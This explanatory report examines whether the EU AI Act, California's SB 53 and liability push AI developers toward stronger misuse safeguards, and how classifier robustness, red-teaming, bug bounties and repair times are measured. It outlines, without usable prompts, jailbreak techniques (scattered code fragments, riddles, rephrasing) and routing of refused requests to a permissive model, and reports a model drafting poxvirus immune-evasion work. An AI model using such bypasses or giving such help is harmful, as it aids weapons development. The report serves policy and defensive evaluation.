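# Do regulation and liability make AI developers build stronger safeguards against misuse?

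## Misuse safeguards and the three legal pressures on developers

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops people from using an AI model to cause serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, began building these safeguards before any law specifically required them. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) now place duties on these companies, and people hurt in an attack carried out with a model's help could try to sue the developer. Developers also have their own reasons to spend on safeguards, so it is hard to say how much of that spending is due to these legal pressures.

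### The layers of a safeguard

No single measure stops a determined attacker, so developers combine several. In refusal training, they train the model to turn down dangerous requests. They also add filters called classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan the user's messages and the model's replies and block the exchange if it looks harmful. Attackers try to get past both with jailbreaks, inputs that draw out help the safeguards should block.

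Early filters checked the user's request and the model's answer separately. Attackers got around them by scattering harmless-looking fragments of a request through computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles and code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built to close these gaps for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A detector called a linear probe applies a simple formula to numbers the model already computes as it writes, so it adds very little computation. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier that evaluates the question and answer together, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about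 5.5% of exchanges to this second stage.

Account checks let a developer relax its filters for people with a legitimate need. Security professionals can apply through Anthropic's verification programme to use its models for work that the filters would otherwise block (Anthropic, 2026). In June 2026, Anthropic also released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners.

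Monitoring catches some of the misuse that other safeguards miss. Staff and software look for patterns of misuse after it happens, and the company can then warn, restrict or ban the user. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* describes a step short of a ban, a more sensitive filter for people who repeatedly break the rules. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and the company banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These totals are a poor measure of protection against weapons or hacking because they cover every kind of rule-breaking, and the 2026 total explicitly includes bans for use from unsupported countries.

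### What the layers cost

The computing needed for misuse filters used to be a serious expense. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found that their first filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues cut the computing cost to 3.5% of that of the earlier kind of filter. Multiplying the two figures suggests that the newer filters would add a little under 1% to the cost of running the model, but this estimate is rough because the two papers used different models.

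Wrongful refusals of legitimate customers are harder to reduce through engineering. The problem has become small for CBRN weapons, where the newer system would have refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. It is harder to solve in cybersecurity, because a request to find the flaw in a program looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it blocked a much wider range of them for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes developers and researchers complaining that an earlier Claude model refused innocuous work.

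Enforcement costs sales too. In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus that a US company must publish before it first sells shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, customers who broke the company's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. If the same share held in that quarter, those customers brought in roughly $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. Most of that revenue may not have involved weapons or hacking, and the company would not have lost all of it by enforcing sooner. Still, a developer might hesitate to look too hard for violations when so much revenue could be affected.

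Safeguards also require staff and can delay releases, which gives rivals time to win customers. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. Later in 2026, it held back the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not good enough for them, according to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

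These figures come from one company, and others may spend more or less. They suggest that the heavy burdens of a strong safeguard are now lost sales, delay and the use of scarce engineers. Publishing a safety policy imposes none of these burdens unless the company changes its behaviour to match.

### Three legal pressures

The AI Act binds companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It places heavier duties on companies whose models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching them. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply.

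California relies on disclosure. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that because the companies hold most of the expertise, the state lets them design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks.

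The threat of lawsuits works differently because it requires no regulator or new statute. After an attack, victims could claim that the developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. The damages a court might award are not capped at a percentage of turnover. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. The warning shows that the company takes the size of a possible loss seriously, but it includes no estimate of how likely a court would be to make the company pay.

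Legal duties also differ in what they require. A process duty requires a company to take certain steps and record them, such as running tests or publishing a framework. An outcome duty requires it to achieve a result, such as a filter that withstands attackers of a given skill. If someone finds a universal jailbreak, one that works across most harmful requests of a kind, a developer under a process duty has broken no rule as long as it ran the required tests and published the required documents. Under an outcome duty, the jailbreak itself may be the breach.

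SB 53 consists mainly of process duties. The AI Act falls between process and outcome duties because it requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as assess them, but sets no numerical standard for how well a filter must resist attack. A negligence suit follows a bad outcome, but its result depends on the company's conduct. Lawmakers have a practical reason to favour process duties. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and the industry has no agreed scale for how serious a given jailbreak is, so a strict outcome duty could put every developer in breach at once. However, a company may be able to meet a process duty with documents alone.

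### Why a law can change spending before it applies

Safeguards take months to build. A year passed between the first filters that Sharma and colleagues described and the cheap system that replaced them. A company that waited until a legal duty took effect would have to launch its next model without an adequate filter or delay the launch to build one. If managers think a law is likely, it is cheaper to start early.

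Companies also expect to be judged later for what they do now. A court hearing a negligence claim would ask what the developer knew and did when it released the model, and old test results and internal messages would be evidence. Stricter rules may also arrive while today's models are still in use. Johnson notes that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the US House of Representatives, promised in September 2026 to make AI regulation a top priority for a new majority, and his party won the House in November. Developers have asked for stricter rules too. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

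The prospect of regulation or lawsuits can also discourage work on safeguards. A company unsure what the final rule will require may delay building them for fear of building the wrong ones, and a company worried about lawsuits may write down less about the dangers it finds.

This makes dates weak evidence about causes. Anthropic published its first voluntary safety policy in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a group that tests AI models, counts twelve companies that had published them by December 2025. Much of this happened before the duties in either law took effect. That timing could mean that the companies needed no law. It could also mean that they were responding to government pressure, since EU legislators were already negotiating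 rules for general-purpose models in 2023 and the companies made their promises to governments.

The effect of SB 53 is clearer in a second framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, weeks before the law took effect. Anthropic says it uses this framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, and it kept the older policy as a voluntary one. The new framework covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the voluntary policy sets no thresholds. The law therefore very probably changed what the company wrote down, and perhaps what it tests, but the framework's existence doesn't show whether any filter became harder to bypass.

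### Rival motives

Any claim that the law caused a safeguard must be a better explanation than the alternatives. Reputation is the most obvious alternative and the hardest to separate from the law. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a sentence from Anthropic's prospectus that lists "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" as dangers to the business. A filter that prevents an attack guards against all three, so a company could truthfully give any of them as its reason for building one.

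Business customers give developers reasons both to strengthen safeguards and to limit them, because they do not want a supplier caught up in a scandal but also do not want it to refuse their work. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the concern about scandal is strong. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to his. Those companies then "become much more interested" in the practice, and he sometimes sees a similar effect among customers. His evidence is his own recollection, and he has a company to promote. He also concedes, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom.

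Founders and staff may build safeguards because they believe the danger is real. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that without the right safeguards the model could help someone make a bioweapon. Neither the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models nor SB 53 applied at the time. Conviction has limits, though, and Mowshowitz reads the company's later prospectus as an attempt to play down how much it would sacrifice for safety. A prospectus is written for investors, so it may understate that willingness, while a founder's essay may overstate it.

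Governments can also give direct orders. Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells rival models, had reportedly got Fable 5 to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* also reports that the government lifted the order after Anthropic added safeguards.

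Of the cases here, this one most closely links a government act to a change in a filter, and the AI Act, SB 53 and lawsuits played no visible part in it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* traces the unpublished order most plausibly to a 2018 statute on export controls and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. It is doubtful that the order made anyone safer. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, dozens of security executives protested, and the new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. Still, crediting the AI Act or SB 53 with a stronger filter at Anthropic in the summer of 2026 requires first ruling out this order as the cause.

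### What depends on the answer

The value of paying academics to develop better filters against bioweapon requests depends partly on what the law will make developers do anyway. If the law will make them build strong filters within a year or two, a foundation's grant mostly pays for work that companies would have done themselves, only sooner. If the law produces only paperwork, the grant may produce protection that nobody else would have paid for, and a foundation that overestimates the law's effect will leave that gap unfilled. Legal pressure can also make grants more useful, because it makes developers more willing to use outside methods, and independent testing becomes more useful when a regulator wants proof.

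Judging how much the law strengthens safeguards requires a way to measure whether they resist attack, because otherwise nobody can tell a stronger filter from more paperwork. The next step is to examine what the AI Act and its Code require, what SB 53 and similar state laws require, and whether a court could hold a developer liable for helping someone build a weapon. Fines, damages and insurance determine how much these legal risks could cost a developer. These questions need answers before anyone can test whether the law, rather than another cause, led developers to invest in safeguards, and whether compliance rewards paperwork or resistance to attack.

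## How to measure whether a safeguard resists attack

Weapons projects take weeks or months, so the attacker who matters most keeps trying after the first refusal. A safeguard can do well on any single measure and still fail against such an attacker. Developers and testers rely on six measures: the attack success rate on a fixed test, the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, the results of bug bounties, the time to fix a reported jailbreak, the share of traffic the safeguard covers, and the rate of wrong refusals.

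### Fixed tests

The attack success rate is the share of a prepared set of attacks that gets harmful help out of a model. The test is easy to run and repeat, so it works well for comparing two versions of a filter. Anthropic's first classifiers cut the rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

The result depends heavily on which questions are in the test set, so a single figure can mislead. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives results for the biology filter that the company was about to release with Claude Opus 4. The filter blocked 64.6% of one public benchmark of hazardous knowledge, 72.3% of a virology benchmark, and everything in the company's own attack-planning trial. The public benchmarks deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions, so the lower figures don't show that the filter failed.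 On 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, the filter blocked 99.7%.

The result also depends on who decides whether an attack has worked. Automated tests usually leave this to another AI model, and a lenient judge counts vague or useless answers as successes. Franco (2026) tried to avoid this in an automated campaign that made hundreds of thousands of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, covering 7,826 distinct harmful requests. Three judge models re-examined every apparent success, and Franco counted only those that a majority confirmed. This makes the count more trustworthy, but the campaign used four families of technique chosen in advance, so it cannot show what an attacker could achieve with a new technique.

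Some tests involve no attack. When Fable 5's cyber filters detect a cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. This is good evidence that the filters recognise undisguised requests, but little evidence of how well they recognise disguised ones.

A fixed test can be very misleading. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 prepared attacks against a filter and five get through, a success rate of 0.5%. An expert then spends 40 hours attacking the same filter. Her first 399 attempts fail and the 400th succeeds, so her success rate is 0.25%, half the rate on the fixed test. But the attempt that succeeds is a universal jailbreak that works on nine out of ten dangerous questions. She can now get answers to most of what she needs to ask, and the failed attempts only took time.

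Even an unskilled attacker can succeed by trying many times. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is about 87% for 400 attempts. If the developer banned the attacker after 50 attempts, the chance would fall to about 22%, provided she could not simply open another account. An expert should do better because she learns from her failures.

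Anthropic's results show a similar gap between test scores and what expert attackers can do. In thousands of hours of attacks on an early version of its filter, experts found no universal jailbreak, yet that version scored only 93.1% on a set of attacks saved from outside testing. The version prepared for release scored 98.3% on the same set, but testers still found several ways to extract dangerous information. Most of what they got was badly degraded.

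### Expert hours and bug bounties

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The hours a skilled red-teamer needs to find a universal jailbreak are a better measure of a safeguard than a success rate, because they show how much effort an attack takes.

The best-known figures come from a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early filter for chemical weapons content. Participants had to get the model to answer eight dangerous questions in detail. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, and four teams got answers to all eight questions and shared $55,000. Anthropic estimates that each of the four teams needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

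The 50-hour figure is limited evidence because it rests on four successes, only one of which HackerOne counts as a true universal jailbreak. Another was borderline, and the other two teams got through with several separate jailbreaks. The classifiers Anthropic later released were also smaller than the filter tested and tuned to refuse fewer legitimate requests, and the company warns that they might be easier to beat.

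The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, though, because participants received feedback on whether their answers were correct, which someone trying to make a weapon would not get. On one question, they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Even people who had already answered seven questions needed at least three more hours to answer the eighth.

A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, successful jailbreaks produced less detailed answers than the same kind of model gave without safeguards. Anthropic takes this as a sign that jailbreaks reduce what an attacker gains, but concedes that participants probably stopped improving their answers once they had passed.

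Total hours can be misleading too, because they may be spread across many people who each work only briefly. In an earlier trial, 405 invited red-teamers spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that extracted nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. That is under eight hours per person invited, while the fastest winner of the public challenge needed 33. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) reports a similar result for Anthropic's defences in January 2026. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours and found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. Judging the strength of this evidence requires knowing how many red-teamers worked long enough to have a realistic chance of finding one.

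A bug bounty pays outsiders for each weakness they report. It keeps testing going after release, and the size of the reward is some evidence of how hard the safeguard is to break. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours. By February 2026 it had raised the maximum to $45,000, and more than 100 people a month were taking part, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

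If a bounty draws few or no reports, the filter may be strong, the reward may be too low, or people who found jailbreaks may have preferred to keep or sell them. Participants in Anthropic's bounty also work on eight set questions, so a jailbreak that fails on those but works on other questions may go unnoticed. Anthropic searches black markets for jailbreaks and would treat a higher price there as evidence that its bounty was failing.

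### Repair time, coverage and wrong refusals

No developer expects to stop every jailbreak, so it matters how quickly they can fix a safeguard. Anthropic tested such a fix on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, split by date. It trained a filter on AI-written variations of the older attacks, and the success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days.

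This result applies mainly to attacks that resemble earlier ones. Anthropic estimated that a fundamentally new kind of attack could take weeks or months to fix. Repair time is also usually measured from when someone reports a jailbreak, which may be long after an attacker began using it.

Coverage is the share of a company's traffic on which the safeguard runs. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that in September 2025 only the Claude Opus 4 family had the company's filters against biological weapons. By February 2026 the company had extended them to some cheaper models, but not to Claude Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4, which it considered too weak to add much risk. It also allowed exemptions, including up to 10,000 for one life sciences company. These choices may be reasonable, but a reader has to know about them. Coverage can also fail by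 accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for eleven months the filters did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors.

The wrong-refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks. It should be reported with every other measure because a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. The rate also depends on which requests are tested. Anthropic's newer CBRN filters would have refused very little ordinary traffic, but most of that traffic has nothing to do with weapons or biology. In the repair test, a different version blocked 17.9% of a set of advanced biology questions before the update and 21.5% after it. A biologist may therefore find a filter obstructive even if its average refusal rate is very low.

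### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

In May 2025 Anthropic combined several of these measures into a single standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard comes from the company's voluntary safety policy and has one part on deployment and another on protecting the model from theft. Anthropic applied it as a precaution, without having established that Opus 4 needed it, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic science education build CBRN weapons.

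The deployment part aims to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. It sets seven criteria:

- Threat modelling: the developer maps the ways an attacker could use the model to cause a catastrophe.
- Defence in depth: it builds several layers, so that one can catch what another misses.
- Red-teaming: it shows that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to keep extracting information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm.
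- Rapid remediation: it finds and fixes jailbreaks quickly enough to stop them from meaningfully adding to the danger.
- Monitoring: it decides in advance what evidence would show that risk is acceptable, and reviews that evidence regularly.
- Trusted users: before it relaxes safeguards for vetted customers, it shows that other controls give equivalent protection.
- Third-party environments: it documents how the model meets the other criteria when it runs on a partner's systems.

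Several of these criteria require a result, such as attackers being "highly unlikely" to succeed, but none specifies a number. Anthropic admits that a precise target is hard to set, because nobody has real-world statistics to calculate the risk of an AI-assisted attack from. It settled on a qualitative test of whether it has identified the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It rejected stricter readings, including one that would require completely effective safeguards, as out of proportion to their benefits.

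The reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and decided that it had passed. Outsiders could check only part of that decision, because the company kept the details of its threat models and its evidence on third-party environments private. The case also depends on the assumption that an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. If a single good session is enough, a jailbreak that works briefly is much more dangerous, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is less confident in its safeguards against that threat.

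One prediction in the 2025 document set a modest target but was specific enough to test. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year.

### The 2026 risk reports

The evidence so far is more encouraging than the prediction. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak of its biological and chemical weapons filters since May 2025. Contractors who monitor private forums and black markets had also found none, though the company concedes that they may not have gained access to the right ones.

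Private testing was less reassuring. Bounty hunters and outside red-teamers found jailbreaks, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped. It had fixed all but the latest by the time it published, but it gave no repair times, so a reader cannot tell whether "longer" means days or months. The company had also scaled back the monitoring that searches past conversations for jailbreaks, one of the layers it had described in 2025, because the results were not useful enough to act on. It still concluded that its safeguards were strong enough, and the slow repairs did not rule this out because "quickly enough" had no numerical limit.

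Anthropic's August report suggests that the company's own testing misses some jailbreaks. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, Mowshowitz finds one detail about the filters most notable: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than all of Anthropic's other channels. Mowshowitz doubts that even AISI is close to the limit of what attackers could find. If that doubt is justified, the absence of public jailbreaks may partly reflect how few highly skilled people are looking for them.

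### Government testers and other companies

AISI, a government body, tests leading models, often before release. Its specialists search for universal jailbreaks and record how long the search takes, which allows a comparison across models that no single developer can make. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the expert time needed to break safeguards against biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between two models released six months apart. This is strong evidence that developers can make attacks take much longer, though AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested. Several hours is still little protection against someone prepared to spend months on a weapon, unless monitoring detects that person first.

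These hours are not directly comparable with the 50 hours in Anthropic's public challenge. AISI's staff are specialists who have attacked many systems, and they sometimes get help that an ordinary attacker would lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, direct access to its classifiers' scores. Such access helps testers find weaknesses faster, which is useful for fixing them, but it makes the testers' time a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need.

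Davies writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at AISI found attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and worked with both companies to fix them. A good result can quickly become outdated as new attack methods appear. CNAS reports that in February 2026, a month after Anthropic's defences withstood 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, AISI developed a more powerful attack on closed models, whose internal workings outsiders cannot inspect.

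Comparing companies became harder later that year. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. If that continues, the public will lose its best independent measure of how much effort experts need to break a safeguard, just as models become more capable. Developers' own publications do not fill the gap. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own safeguard failures.

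A shared severity scale would make results easier to compare, and Anthropic has drafted one for cybersecurity, according to SecurityBrief UK. On this scale, a jailbreak counts as severe only if it offers more than widely available tools do, or if it substantially reduces the skill, time or money a harmful task requires. This excludes answers that are embarrassing but harmless. However, the number of severe jailbreaks could fall because public tools improved, even if no filter got stronger. Developers also have an interest in keeping that number low, which is a good reason for someone else to do the grading.

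### Evidence from real use

Real attackers choose their own goals and use whatever accounts they can get, so their behaviour can expose weaknesses that tests miss. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and much of the work could equally have led to vaccines or medicines.

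Two of the cases suggest that the filters block dangerous requests on the subjects they were built for. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In the other case, a researcher planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of it took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these weaker models gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

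The same cases show how people get around a filter without breaking it. The chikungunya request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer used Claude to write much of the code for a system that took requests Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator could open new ones and was back within days. In the invented example above, a ban cut the attacker's chances from 87% to 22% only because she could not open a new account.

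In the remaining three cases, the filters did not stop the work. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. Two other researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely without obstruction. Anthropic says it designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons. It says that in advanced biology, as in cybersecurity, a filter cannot reliably tell legitimate users from dangerous ones, and concludes that only verified users should get the most advanced biological capabilities.

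*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WDBO, reports Anthropic's statement that it had blocked each malicious activity it identified. In these three cases, "blocked" can only mean that Anthropic closed the accounts after the model had already helped. When a company says it blocked misuse, readers should check whether it stopped the model from helping or closed the accounts afterward.

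None of this shows how often misuse succeeds, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and can describe only what it detected. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic gives no estimate of what it missed for either figure, so a rise in either could mean more misuse or better detection.

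### What to ask for before calling a safeguard robust

The minimum evidence that a safeguard resists attack is a recent test of the deployed version, using the released model and settings. The testers should be independent of the developer and have enough skill, time and reward to make a serious attempt. The results should include how many hours each tester worked, what counted as a universal jailbreak, and how useful the extracted answers were. A score on a fixed test can support this evidence but cannot replace it.

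A reader should also ask how many days the developer took to fix the jailbreaks testers found, and whether anyone attacked the safeguard again afterwards. The developer should disclose which models, customers and internal systems run without the safeguard, and how easily a banned user can return. It should report wrong refusals across all traffic and separately for the people most likely to encounter them, such as biologists and security researchers. If a new model or a stronger attack method has appeared since the test, the developer needs to repeat the test.

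## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require of safeguards

The EU AI Act leaves most of the detail about safeguards to the voluntary Code of Practice. The Act does not specify how many hours of expert attack a filter must withstand, or how quickly a developer must repair one that fails. The Code comes closer to setting a standard for robustness, but it lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

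### Article 55

The duties that bear most directly on misuse safeguards are in the EU AI Act's *Article 55*. A company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must do four things:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing".
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from developing, selling or using the model.
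- Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Adversarial testing includes red-teaming, so a developer that never tried to jailbreak its own model would struggle to show that it had complied. The first and third duties are mostly about process. The duty to mitigate requires a result, but the article doesn't define how much mitigation is enough.

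These duties apply only to the most capable models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

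The threshold measures the computation used in training, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety rules assumed that the rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. In July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. A smaller model could also fall below the threshold and still be quite capable in biology. Article 55 would then cover it only if the Commission designated it.

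The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on sale when the duties began, such as Claude Opus 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. A developer that tested its filter thoroughly and fixed problems promptly would therefore have a good defence if someone still found a universal jailbreak, unlike one that released its model knowing the filter was weak. The same maximum fine applies to a company that withholds information or access from the Commission. How strong an incentive a fine of this size creates depends on how likely the fine is.

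### The Code applied to a biological weapons risk

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission spent nine months drafting the Code. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and misuse falls under the last of these, the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The table shows what a developer has to do if it has signed this chapter and is preparing to release a model that might help someone with basic training in biology to make a dangerous virus. The AI Office, in the last column, is the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

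| Step | What the developer must do | Kind of duty | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Assess CBRN weapons and write scenarios of misuse | Process | The Code names the risk, and the developer chooses the scenarios |
| Evaluate the model | Test what it can do, normally with outside evaluators as well | Process | The Code requires state-of-the-art methods |
| Set acceptable risk | Define measurable levels of capability and a safety margin | Process | The developer |
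| Apply mitigations | Build safeguards that hold up under attack | Outcome, with no number attached | The developer first, then the AI Office if it disagrees |
| Test the mitigations | Attack the safeguards and assess how well they work | Process | The developer, using state-of-the-art methods |
| Decide on release | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Outcome | The developer, by its own criteria |
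| Report | Send the AI Office the evidence and reasoning | Process | The Code lists the contents |

The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The CBRN risk includes a model making an attack much easier for malicious people to carry out or much more destructive.

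The developer has more freedom in writing the scenarios. A novice following instructions for a known virus would need different help from a trained virologist planning a new experiment. Anthropic designed its biology filter for novices, and it did not stop some skilled researchers. A developer that wrote only novice scenarios might complete every later step without testing any scenario that involves an expert. The chapter calls for an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail, so the AI Office could object to such a narrow choice, but it would have to show that the choice was inappropriate.

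#### Evaluating the model

The next step is to find out what the model could do for an attacker. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the attackers in the scenarios. They must also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. It gives a doctorate or three years of relevant work as examples of the experience testers should have.

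The chapter also requires testing by "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" unless one of two exceptions applies. One exception is for a new model that is about as safe as, or safer than, a suitable earlier one. Any model sold before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can be the earlier model, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This exception could exempt many cheaper models, but probably not a company's strongest new model, which will usually score higher on tests of dangerous capabilities than the models before it.

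The other exception covers a developer that searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and still finds none. It may go ahead without the evaluation, but it must treat the gap as an extra source of uncertainty when it judges the risk.

After the tests, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word such as "moderate". This flexibility is understandable given the lack of statistics on such attacks, but it makes companies' estimates hard to compare.

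#### Setting the level of acceptable risk

The developer defines tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, to judge whether the risk is acceptable. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A tier might begin where novices who use the model complete a laboratory procedure twice as often as novices who don't. The developer describes which safeguards each tier requires and explains why they would make the risk acceptable. It also adds a safety margin, which must allow for people getting around the safeguards.

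The chapter does not limit how much risk a company may accept. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considered it critical that developers set their criteria in advance, so that they cannot adjust their risk tolerance to suit a particular launch. This requirement does constrain companies, but less than CSET suggests. A company does not have to finalise its safety framework until two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and by then it may have seen many of the test results. It can also revise the framework later if it records what it changed and why. The AI Office could then see if a company had changed its criteria to suit a launch, but the public might not.

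#### Applying and testing the safeguards

The central requirement, in Measure 5.1, is that misuse safeguards be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The chapter gives jailbreaking as an example of such pressure. It lists several kinds of safeguard that a developer could use, including refusal training, input and output filters, and access restricted to vetted users, but requires none of them in particular.

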